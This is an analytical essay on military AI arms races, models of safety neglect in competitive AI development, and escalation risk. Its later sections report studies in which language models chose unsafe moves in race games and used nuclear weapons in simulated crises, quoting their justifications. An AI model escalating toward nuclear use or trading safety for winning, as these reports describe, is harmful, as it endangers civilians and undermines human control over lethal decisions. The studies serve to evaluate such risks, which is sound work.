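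The timing doesn't suggest that China and the United States were simply responding to each other. China introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, ten years before the Pentagon launched Project Maven, its programme for finding targets in drone and satellite images. China's national AI plan came out in 2017, within months of Maven, which is probably too soon for it to have been a response.

The purchases are better evidence of rivalry. Kathleen Hicks, then the American deputy defence secretary, announced the Replicator drone programme in 2023 as an answer to China's greater numbers of ships, missiles and people. Many of the PLA's AI requests were for ways to counter American submarines and satellites. Each side was responding more to the other's conventional forces than to its AI, and might have bought much the same things even if the other had no AI programme.

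Russia and Ukraine offer a clearer case of direct response, because the new technology addressed one specific obstacle. Russian forces jammed the signals between Ukrainian drones and their pilots, and Ukraine added AI that helps pilots lock on to targets and get around the jamming. But the two countries were already at war, when armies have strong reasons to adapt quickly, so the case is only a rough guide to how rivals behave in peacetime.

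The United States has also responded to China's military AI with export controls and blacklists. American officials fear that advanced chips will help to modernise the PLA, and the close ties between China's civilian and military sectors make it harder for them to tell a harmless buyer from a dangerous one. Here a Chinese policy did change an American one, but Richardson's equations would not capture this change because they cover only what each side spends on arms.

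American politicians talk as if they were in a race. Arbel and Tokson collect examples, including the White House's claim that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and Hegseth's view that military AI "is going to be a race". The Senate Appropriations Committee's statement on its 2027 bill names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as threats. It also gives domestic reasons, namely that American operations in 2026 showed that munitions stocks were too small and that the Pentagon was buying new technology too slowly.

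Other budget documents put more emphasis on industry. The Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026) quotes President Trump justifying a $1.5 trillion budget by citing "very troubled and dangerous times", without naming a rival. The overview's first heading is about strengthening American industry, and the reconciliation request includes more for the defence industrial base ($113.1 billion) than for new technology and autonomy. Cushman's *Pentagon budget 2027* reports that Hurst, who presented the budget, listed its aims as industry, readiness and staying ahead of adversaries.

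Recent wars also motivate spending. Toh and Ayoub attribute the Pentagon's investment in autonomy partly to the war in Ukraine, and the Associated Press' *US military pushes for boost in 2027 spending on drones* (2026) connects the latest spending request to the war with Iran. In Europe, much of the spending stems from doubts about American protection and suppliers, and from the hope of new jobs. These motives do not depend on a Chinese AI programme.

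Public statements are weak evidence for or against an arms race. Technology lobbyists have invoked the race with China to argue against state regulation of AI, and a ministry that wants a larger budget has a similar incentive to invoke it. Silence also proves little, because a government may avoid mentioning a race so as not to offend a trading partner.

Talk of a race may also help to cause one. Arbel and Tokson call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, also argues that seeing the competition as a race shapes budgets and military planning. This is plausible, and it fits Richardson's model if officials respond to what they believe a rival is spending. But it is hard to test, because the officials who talk most about a race may be the ones who wanted to spend more anyway.

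### A race with more runners

Bego argues that competition in AI is spreading from the United States and China to middle powers. By one estimate she cites, American and European defence start-ups raised $7.7 billion in venture capital in the first ten months of 2025, more than twice the total for 2024. EU countries spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, nearly twice as much as a decade earlier. That is an average rise of about 7% a year before inflation, below Wallace's threshold, although most of the increase has come since 2022.

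Bego writes that many of these governments hope AI will make up for shortages of time, money and soldiers, and bring exports and influence. They aren't trying to build the world's best model. She divides the AI race into three: developing the most advanced systems, spreading AI through the economy, and finding new uses for it. Smaller countries have a better chance in the last two.

Some states already have an advantage from experience. Israel's AI industry ranks seventh in the world by one measure, though its economy ranks 29th, and many of its technology workers have served in the armed forces. Ukraine and Turkey use their knowledge of drones to win partners abroad. South Korea built up its arms industry under constant threat from North Korea and now exports widely.

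Bego calls her projections speculative. The gap remains wide, with investment in defence technology still about three times higher in the United States than in NATO's European members combined. She suggests that a fall in AI companies' share prices could narrow the gap if buyers turned to cheaper open models. Such a fall could also leave the smaller countries' start-ups without investors.

Most of what Bego describes is commercial and technological competition. How far it adds to an arms race depends on which states are arming against each other, and Richardson's model illustrates how much that matters. If each state has a grievance term of 1 and a cost term of 0.5, and reacts to each rival with a strength of 0.2, two rivals settle at an arms level of 3.3 each and three settle at 10 each. With four, arms levels keep rising without limit, even though no state reacts more strongly to any one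 rival than before.

That result holds only if all four are rivals. France doesn't buy more drones because Britain has some, and allies who divide the work may each spend less. But their adversaries may treat them as a bloc. Russia could see a French robot unit as an addition to NATO's forces, even if France funds it partly to depend less on the United States.

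## How racing can lead competitors to neglect safety

Competition could push both sides to put unreliable systems into service, even if it is too small to show up in Richardson's spending equations. Researchers have built several mathematical models of this problem, mostly for advanced civilian AI. Since July 2026 there has also been some experimental evidence.

### A race in which safety costs speed

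Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, wrote a short model that much of the later work builds on. The journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the race works like this:

1. Each team has a capability, a number between 0 and some maximum, which stands for its talent, money and other resources.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
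3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster that hurts everyone.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, which measures how much it minds the rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

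Suppose there are two sides and each knows the other's capability. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be while still winning. What limits it is the side behind, which can win by taking fewer precautions. Call the leader's safety s, its lead d and the enmity e. The side behind has two options:

- It can accept defeat, which is worth s × (1 − e) to it.
- It can cut its own safety just far enough to win, to slightly below s − d, which is then also its chance of success.

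It accepts defeat if s × (1 − e) is at least s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d / e. The leader therefore sets its safety at its lead divided by the enmity, or at 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. The table applies the formula to a lead of 0.2.

| | Enmity 0.8 | Enmity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's safety | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 | 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 |
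| Chance of disaster | 75% | 50% |
| Value of accepting defeat | 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Value of cutting safety to win | 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 |

The last two rows match, so the leader's rival gains nothing by reducing safety. If the leader had chosen a safety of 0.5 when enmity was 0.8, the rival could have won with a safety of almost 0.3. Winning would have been worth nearly 0.3 to the rival, compared with 0.1 for accepting defeat.

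In Armstrong and colleagues' model, halving the enmity between two sides improves safety as much as doubling the leader's advantage. If the sides are evenly matched, neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain, even though both would have preferred a safe victory by either side unless enmity is at its maximum. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

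### Why more information can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues compared three cases in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each team knows only its own, or every team knows all teams' capabilities. They thought the first case was close to the state of AI research at the time, because teams knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

The table applies their formulas to two pairs of rivals. When the maximum capability is high, differences in ability tend to outweigh anything a team can gain by skimping on safety.

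| What each side knows | Chance of disaster: maximum capability 2, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster: maximum capability 0.5, enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 72% |
| Both sides' | 42% | 35% |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when the sides don't know how close the race is. Cutting precautions makes a side's victory more dangerous, but it changes who wins only if the race is close. A side that can't tell whether it is close therefore has little reason to take the risk, but each side has a strong reason once both know they are nearly level.

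A side that knows only its own capability takes large risks when that capability is low. If capabilities vary widely, a dangerous winner is therefore unlikely, because both sides would have to be weak. In the race in the right-hand column, both sides are always weak. Knowing the gap between their capabilities makes that race safer, because there is so little enmity that even a small lead makes the side behind give up.

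More competitors usually increase the risk of disaster. With a maximum capability of 2, an enmity of 1 and full information, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%. With no information, the same change raises it from zero to 60%.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can also hinder the trust that an agreement needs, and the result about information looks less general in light of later models, so it is not a simple argument for secrecy.

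### When the leader can still lose

In the original model, the competitor with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, apply the model to states and add luck through a number called decisiveness, which sets how reliably a lead in score produces a win. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 77% when it is 6, and almost always when it is 50.

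As decisiveness grows without limit, their formula for the leader's safety becomes the lead divided by enmity, which provides a check on the derivation above. When decisiveness is lower, both states are more careful because cutting corners gains them less. The finding about information can then reverse. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, full information is more dangerous than private information above a decisiveness of about 6, and safer below it. States that learn they are far apart compete less, and when luck matters enough, states that learn they are level no longer gain much by taking risks.

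Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Secrecy had let the false belief that the United States was behind drive its missile build-up, but this isn't evidence that the Americans tested their missiles less.

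The atomic bomb is a closer fit. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. Once governments became confident that a bomb would work, they spent heavily and kept the research secret. The Americans went ahead with the first test although Edward Teller had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. They hadn't ignored the danger, since his colleagues had calculated that this was very unlikely.

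*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can either wait and learn more about a technology before using it, or use a more or less powerful version at once. A state that uses the more powerful version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster.

The state behind waits if enmity is moderate or if it is too weak to have much chance of winning. The danger then rises if it catches up, as Armstrong and colleagues would predict. But if enmity is high and the state behind is fairly capable, it takes risks with safety, because waiting would probably mean defeat. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is near enough to win, but only by cheating. In that situation a close race is safer than an uneven one.

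They also find that making a technology safer can backfire. In one example with enmity of 0.3, both states always use the most powerful version they have if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17% per attempt. Above about 20%, they can settle on using only weaker versions or waiting. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because it could lead both states to use a powerful version they had been avoiding. Large improvements in safety still help. Higher enmity never lowers the risk in their model.

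A third change is to let competitors observe and respond to each other over a long period. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger depends on how far the more advanced company is ahead of that research. Both companies race if the danger is low, but if it is high, the leader stops and waits for safety research to catch up. At levels in between, either pattern can last, depending largely on what each company expects the other to do.

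In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder. A company that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it gains more by abandoning restraint. Knowing a rival's position can be dangerous in a single short race but helpful in a long competition where each side can respond to the other. The model describes profit-seeking companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

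### What people did in an experimental race

All these models assume that players calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested what people actually do. They adapted a type of game in which teams choose at each step whether to follow safety precautions. Theorists had already studied such games, for example in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020).

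They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each person played a company racing against one other person's company. In every round both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, with these results:

| Your choice | Your progress | Your payoff if the rival plays Safe | Your payoff if the rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 step | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 1.5 steps | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk that differed between groups.

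| Maximum risk | People in the main analysis | Share of Unsafe choices from round two |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers later added the 10% group, whose members did play Unsafe somewhat more often.

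The game's design partly explains the high, seemingly reckless rates of Unsafe play at the 90% level. In a nine-round race, a player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who always played Safe would win with only a 10% chance of a setback. This approach was worth about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for each player if both always played Safe. One Unsafe choice added this much because the prize was large and one extra half-step was enough to win it.

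The paper's title overstates the evidence. The finding in the title comes from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han planned only after their predictions had failed. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, players who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was borderline, with a p-value of 0.048 or 0.113 depending on whether the analysis accounted for a player's opening move. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimate pointed the other way, with players who were ahead more likely to play Unsafe again.

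There is better evidence that players imitate their rivals. In one analysis, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. The link was much weaker in the type of analysis planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout.

The experiment also can't show that competition itself makes people less careful, because everyone in it faced a rival and no comparison group worked alone for the same reward. A setback in the experiment hurt only the winner, whereas the disasters in the models hurt everyone.

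### Language models in the same race

In August 2026 Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the game with seven language models, each playing 60 times. Fernández Domingos and Han were among the co-authors. This is how often each player chose Unsafe in the first five rounds:

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
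| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite fell between the other two Gemini models. Most of the models played in a narrow range of ways, which is a larger difference than the averages show. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into 11 common patterns of play, and all 11 occurred among the people. Every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into just two. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but about half its games fitted none of the patterns.

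People's choices depended mostly on what their rival had just done, as did Claude Sonnet 5's. GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on the gap in progress, and those of two Gemini models depended more on the level of risk.

In games with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, which fits the idea that competitors take more risks when they fall behind. The pattern reversed when the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, with rates of 63% when leading and 50% when last. A short description in the prompt could therefore affect the model's choices more than its position in the race.

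A model may play this game without understanding it. Pham and colleagues checked this in detail for an eighth model, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The larger models may do better, but language models' predictions of how rival governments would behave would probably still vary too little and depend on the choice of model and the wording of the prompt. The same problem affects simulated nuclear crises.

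### When self-interest favours a pause

The danger of racing might make it better for a state to stop, but critics of a moratorium argue that each state would still gain by racing while the other paused. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that this depends on how bad a disaster would be. They discuss superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in almost all economically important work.

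Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose to race or to pause. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. They set the value of winning at 1 and allow the harm from a catastrophe to exceed it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a disaster is at most as bad as a rival's victory at maximum enmity.

The table shows the cost, calculated from the model's formulas, at which pausing becomes the better choice for two evenly matched states. The winner's advantage is 1 if the loser gets nothing. Uncertainty refers to whether anyone can build superintelligence at all, and the greater it is, the less a head start matters.

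| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Pause if the rival also pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | Cost above 1.6 | Cost above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | Cost above 0.8 | Cost above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | Cost above 0.8 | Cost above 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if the harm from a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times the value of winning. If the harm would be more than 8.9 times that value, both pause whatever the other does. Between these thresholds, each state pauses if it trusts the other to pause, and races if it doesn't.

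When one state has a lead, the two may choose differently. With a lead of 0.2, the assumptions of the first row and a catastrophe three times as bad as victory is good, the leading state pauses but the other races. The leader still has about a 62% chance of winning, so it prefers to keep the risk down, while its rival must accept more risk to have much chance of winning.

The argument shows that racing isn't always the selfish choice. It is weaker as a case for a moratorium, because in the model a state that pauses can still win the race. If two equal states both pause, each still has a 50% chance of getting superintelligence first, with no risk of catastrophe. This is closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to a ban. A real pause would keep both states from getting superintelligence, at least while it lasted, and might leave some risk. Roussel and colleagues also accept that self-interest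 may not be enough to make states pause if neither can check what the other is doing.

Officials' beliefs about the danger matter as much as the actual danger. Roussel and colleagues think concern is growing, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the new government institutes for AI safety. Most of that evidence is from 2023 and 2024, well before the Pentagon adopted "Military AI Dominance" as an aim. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced AI, and the heads of several rival companies supported him, according to Fudenberg and Koh. But companies can't commit their governments to slowing down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is more pessimistic, forecasting that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was to lag behind a rival.

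### How far this applies to defence ministries

The 15% chance of catastrophe and the single prize apply to a race for superintelligence, not to a ministry buying drones or targeting software. Ministries upgrade and replace these systems over time, so a rival that is behind this year can catch up later. A small lead rarely settles the outcome, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call low decisiveness, and competitors therefore have less reason to cut corners on safety.

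The lack of a finish line also adds risk, because every new system could cause an accident, whether it belongs to the winner or the loser. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model to cover this. If both states' precautions count equally towards the overall risk, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own capability, each state's effort on safety falls to 55% of what it would otherwise be (unless it was already at the maximum). This is because a state's precautions slow only its own development, while its rival shares the benefit.

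Testing is probably the most important difference. In all these models safety slows a competitor down, but an army also tests a drone to find out whether it will work. If the drone fails when an enemy jams it, fixing the fault makes it both safer and more useful in battle. If, because of such benefits, each unit of safety lowered a competitor's score by only half a unit, the leader's safety would double under the derivation from Armstrong's model. In the example with an enmity of 0.8, it would rise from 0.25 to 0.5, the same increase that halving the enmity would produce.

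This reasoning covers only the faults that would hurt the army itself. Software that sometimes mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one may still help an army win battles, and the people harmed by such mistakes don't decide how long to test it. The same is true of a system that makes a rival wrongly fear an attack. A ministry in a hurry is likely to cut testing for these faults first.

Of these arguments, the one about a moratorium applies least well to military AI. A faulty drone is unlikely to harm a state more than losing a war would, so most military AI falls well below the thresholds at which Roussel and colleagues expect states to stop. A failure that helped start a nuclear war would be an exception.

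Stafford and colleagues doubt that Britain would trade safety for speed to catch up with a new American weapon, but think Russia might, because it is more hostile to the United States. French and British efforts to depend less on American suppliers therefore give those governments little reason to neglect testing, though their fear of Russia could lead them to do so.

Secrecy makes it hard to say which version of the model applies. The private-information case is the closest, because a ministry knows roughly what its own systems can do but has to guess about its rival's. That guess can be badly wrong, as American estimates of Soviet missiles were, and a government may think it is behind when it isn't. In the models of Emery-Xu and colleagues and of Stafford and colleagues, a capable state that makes this mistake may take more risks. Secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to reward each other's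 caution, because neither can see it.

Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, expressed the trade-off in these models when he said that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". His statement is evidence of his priorities, but not that the Pentagon has skipped any particular test. To show that racing leads ministries to neglect safety, researchers would need to compare how long ministries tested similar systems when they felt more and less pressure from a rival, and how often those systems later failed. None of the models or experiments uses such records, and ministries keep many of them secret.

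## How military AI could make war or nuclear escalation likelier

Cutting tests short makes accidents more likely, but military AI could also raise the risk of war even when it works as intended. It could make wars politically easier to start, leave less time to catch errors, reveal nuclear forces that a rival relies on keeping hidden, and make it harder for governments to judge each other's strength. Each of these arguments has good counterarguments, and little of the evidence comes from real crises.

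### Fewer soldiers at risk

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that the deaths of a country's own soldiers are a large part of what makes war politically difficult for its government. If machines do more of the fighting, fewer soldiers would die, and leaders may start wars they would otherwise have avoided. Invading a much weaker country would meet less opposition at home. The researchers also expect more small clashes between equally matched countries, and any of these clashes could grow into a larger war.

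They assume, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than human soldiers would. Their argument still holds under that assumption, and it gets stronger as the weapons improve, because better weapons can replace more soldiers. They also predict that a weaker country that cannot kill an invader's troops might turn to terrorism or assassination to inflict losses on the invader. They propose keeping a significant number of human soldiers on the battlefield.

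Few governments would accept that remedy, since it would expose soldiers to avoidable danger. Unmanned weapons can also make a clash easier to contain. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. That decision would have been harder if a pilot had died. But a government may also be more willing to send a drone than a pilot into disputed airspace.

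Nobody has yet shown that countries with autonomous weapons start more wars, and too few countries have used such weapons for long enough to allow a comparison. The argument that leaders will go to war more readily if they risk fewer soldiers is most convincing when a strong state attacks a weak one. Leaders of nuclear powers considering war with each other have much more to fear than losing soldiers.

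### Less time to notice a mistake

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the computer and reported a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, ask whether a military AI system would allow that kind of disobedience.

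*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) suggests that human oversight might not prevent accidental escalation, because of two familiar problems with automation. People often trust a computer's conclusions too much (automation bias), so an officer in Stanislav Petrov's position might believe a false missile warning. Computers can also act before anyone has time to intervene. In 2010 automated trading helped to wipe about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes, and although the market recovered, nobody could undo a nuclear strike.

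Faster analysis can also give people more time to think. If missiles take 30 minutes to arrive and software cuts the analysis of a warning from ten minutes to one, leaders gain nine minutes. They lose those minutes if the armed forces shorten the whole procedure to match the software's speed. Commanders in a conventional war have a strong reason to shorten it, because a mobile missile launcher may move within the hour.

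### Speed in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, a targeting system from the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That averages one target every 86 seconds, but the average doesn't show how long anyone spent checking each target. A hundred teams working in parallel would have had almost two and a half hours per target, and planners may have prepared many of the strikes before the war.

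One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

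Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

These accounts may be compatible. If an old file listed the school as a military building, the software could have passed on that mistake without making a new one. A person approving the strike from the same file would have had little reason to stop it. Final human approval is a safeguard only if the approver has both the time and another source to check the target.

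Armed forces made this kind of mistake long before they had such software. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, causing a crisis between the United States and China, a nuclear power. Washington blamed a targeting error and outdated maps. AI could make such errors more frequent by letting an armed force act on many more outdated files in a day. That may have happened at Minab, but the public evidence doesn't establish it.

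### Finding what a rival has hidden

Missile submarines stabilise a crisis only while they stay hidden. AI might detect a submarine's sound amid ocean noise, which the PLA has asked suppliers to attempt, or find a mobile launcher in thousands of satellite images.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also consider unforeseen technologies. If AI speeds up research in general, the leading state might discover a new kind of missile defence or a way to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in a single strike. Fear of such a breakthrough could prompt the early attack that Arbel and Tokson warn about.

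A safe first strike requires tracking all of a rival's submarines. Suppose a country has four at sea and an enemy has a 90% chance of locating each one, independently of the others. The chance of locating all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. That leaves roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one submarine survives to fire back, and a government would have to be reckless to attack on those odds. If the chance for each submarine is 50%, the enemy finds all four only about 6% of the time. The country under threat can also use AI to plan better routes and decoys.

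The greater danger may therefore come from the defender's fear. Odds of success that should deter an attacker may still frighten the admirals whose submarines are being tracked. They might let junior commanders fire without orders from the capital, or plan to launch at the first warning of an attack. Either step makes an accidental war more likely, even if the other side never meant to attack.

### Not knowing what a rival's AI can do

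Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but they can't see whether a parked drone needs a pilot or chooses its own targets, and a software update could change that overnight. Planners who don't know what a rival's drones can do will tend to prepare for the worst.

Soviet leaders used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz recount that officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their suspicions. The biased results made an existing fear look objective and contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

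Uncertainty also makes accidents harder to explain. If a military AI system attacks something by mistake, its owner has to persuade the other side that the attack was unintentional. Fujimoto and Benz point out that the owner may not know why the system failed, and so can't credibly promise that it won't fail again.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues described "mutual assured AI malfunction", a form of deterrence in which any state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. This deterrence relies on each government judging correctly how close its rivals are to dominance. A government that overestimated a rival's progress might attack a project that threatened nobody.

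But uncertainty can also restrain governments. A government that doesn't know whether its weapons will get past a rival's defences has a good reason not to attack. Whether leaders act on caution or fear probably depends on whether they believe waiting will make their position worse. *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (Black, 2026) similarly treats AI's effect on the balance of power as dependent on organisation and doctrine as well as technology.

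### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Since 2024 researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see how the models handle a crisis. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation eight copies of one model ran eight countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly. They tended to build up arms against each other and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

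Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, replied that simple changes could reduce escalation. They partly repeated the experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B, and ran each version ten times. Making the model's output less random cut the average escalation score by 48%. Asking the model to list ways to de-escalate before acting cut the score by 57%, and nuclear attacks fell to zero. But tension still rose during the 14 days in every version, and an official who wanted aggressive options could presumably write a prompt with the opposite effect.

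Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and a longer contest between two nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with 329 turns in all. Each model met each rival six times and a copy of itself once. Each turn worked as follows:

1. Both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move.
2. Each announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could be different. There were 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.
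3. The game revealed both actions at once, and the side that had escalated further generally gained territory.
4. A nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of an accident that made it more severe. Only the side responsible learned that it was an accident.

Each game could last up to 40 turns but ended early if one side gained a large enough lead in territory. Twelve of the games had an explicit deadline.

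At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. In 76%, the models reached threats of strategic nuclear attack, meaning an attack on the enemy's homeland. A model reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser but still extreme step that the accident rule turned into all-out war.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time.

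The models' written reasons were often calm. GPT-5.2 described one set of nuclear strikes as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater", just before an accident turned the strikes into all-out war. Claude justified one escalation by writing that it "cannot afford to appear weak". Gemini threatened the enemy's cities and wrote that "we either win together or perish together".

Payne concludes that the taboo against using nuclear weapons did little to restrain the models. But the rules rewarded escalation, because the side that escalated further usually gained ground. Some instructions also encouraged action by warning that an opportunity "may not come again". A player trying to win under those rules would use nuclear weapons fairly often, regardless of what it might recommend to a real government.

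The rules can't fully explain the results, since different models behaved very differently under the same rules. In one game, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

### How much the design of the test matters

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, got far more restrained answers by asking separate questions instead of running a long game. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. Every model chose a nuclear attack in less than 2% of answers, but chose a nuclear threat in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

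In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested models in a scenario that favoured a nuclear launch. Each model advised a country in the last round of a board game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. Launching guaranteed victory, and the prompt didn't mention casualties or ethics. Five of the nine models launched in most runs under every condition.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, so its results show how much the task matters.

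| Test | GPT-5.2's task | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Win a crisis lasting up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Win before time runs out | Every game |
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Make the last move against an enemy that can't retaliate | 93–100% of runs |

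Payne's deadlines came with different stories, so the time limit may not account for the whole difference between the first two rows.

The language used can also affect whether a model launches. In the version of Touchent's game where neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. Touchent suggests this is because Japanese text about nuclear weapons carries more associations with their victims. GPT-5.2 launched almost every time in both languages.

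Models can also give different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues put every prompt to each model five times, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24% of them, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or attack 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. That gap could reflect real differences in nuclear policy as well as bias.

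### What a simulation can show about real governments

These studies test language models, and governments may behave differently. Leaders can die in a war they start, and they answer to generals, allies and voters. They can also stall, telephone the other side or ask for more information, which the fixed options in Jensen and colleagues' study didn't allow. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, whereas Payne's models used them in nearly every game. Payne adds that luck may partly explain why states haven't, because there have been only a few crises that might have led to nuclear use.

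There is some direct evidence that language models and people choose differently. Jensen and colleagues cite an experiment by Max Lamparth and others in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China. As with the civilian race game, the models' choices are a poor guide to what people would do.

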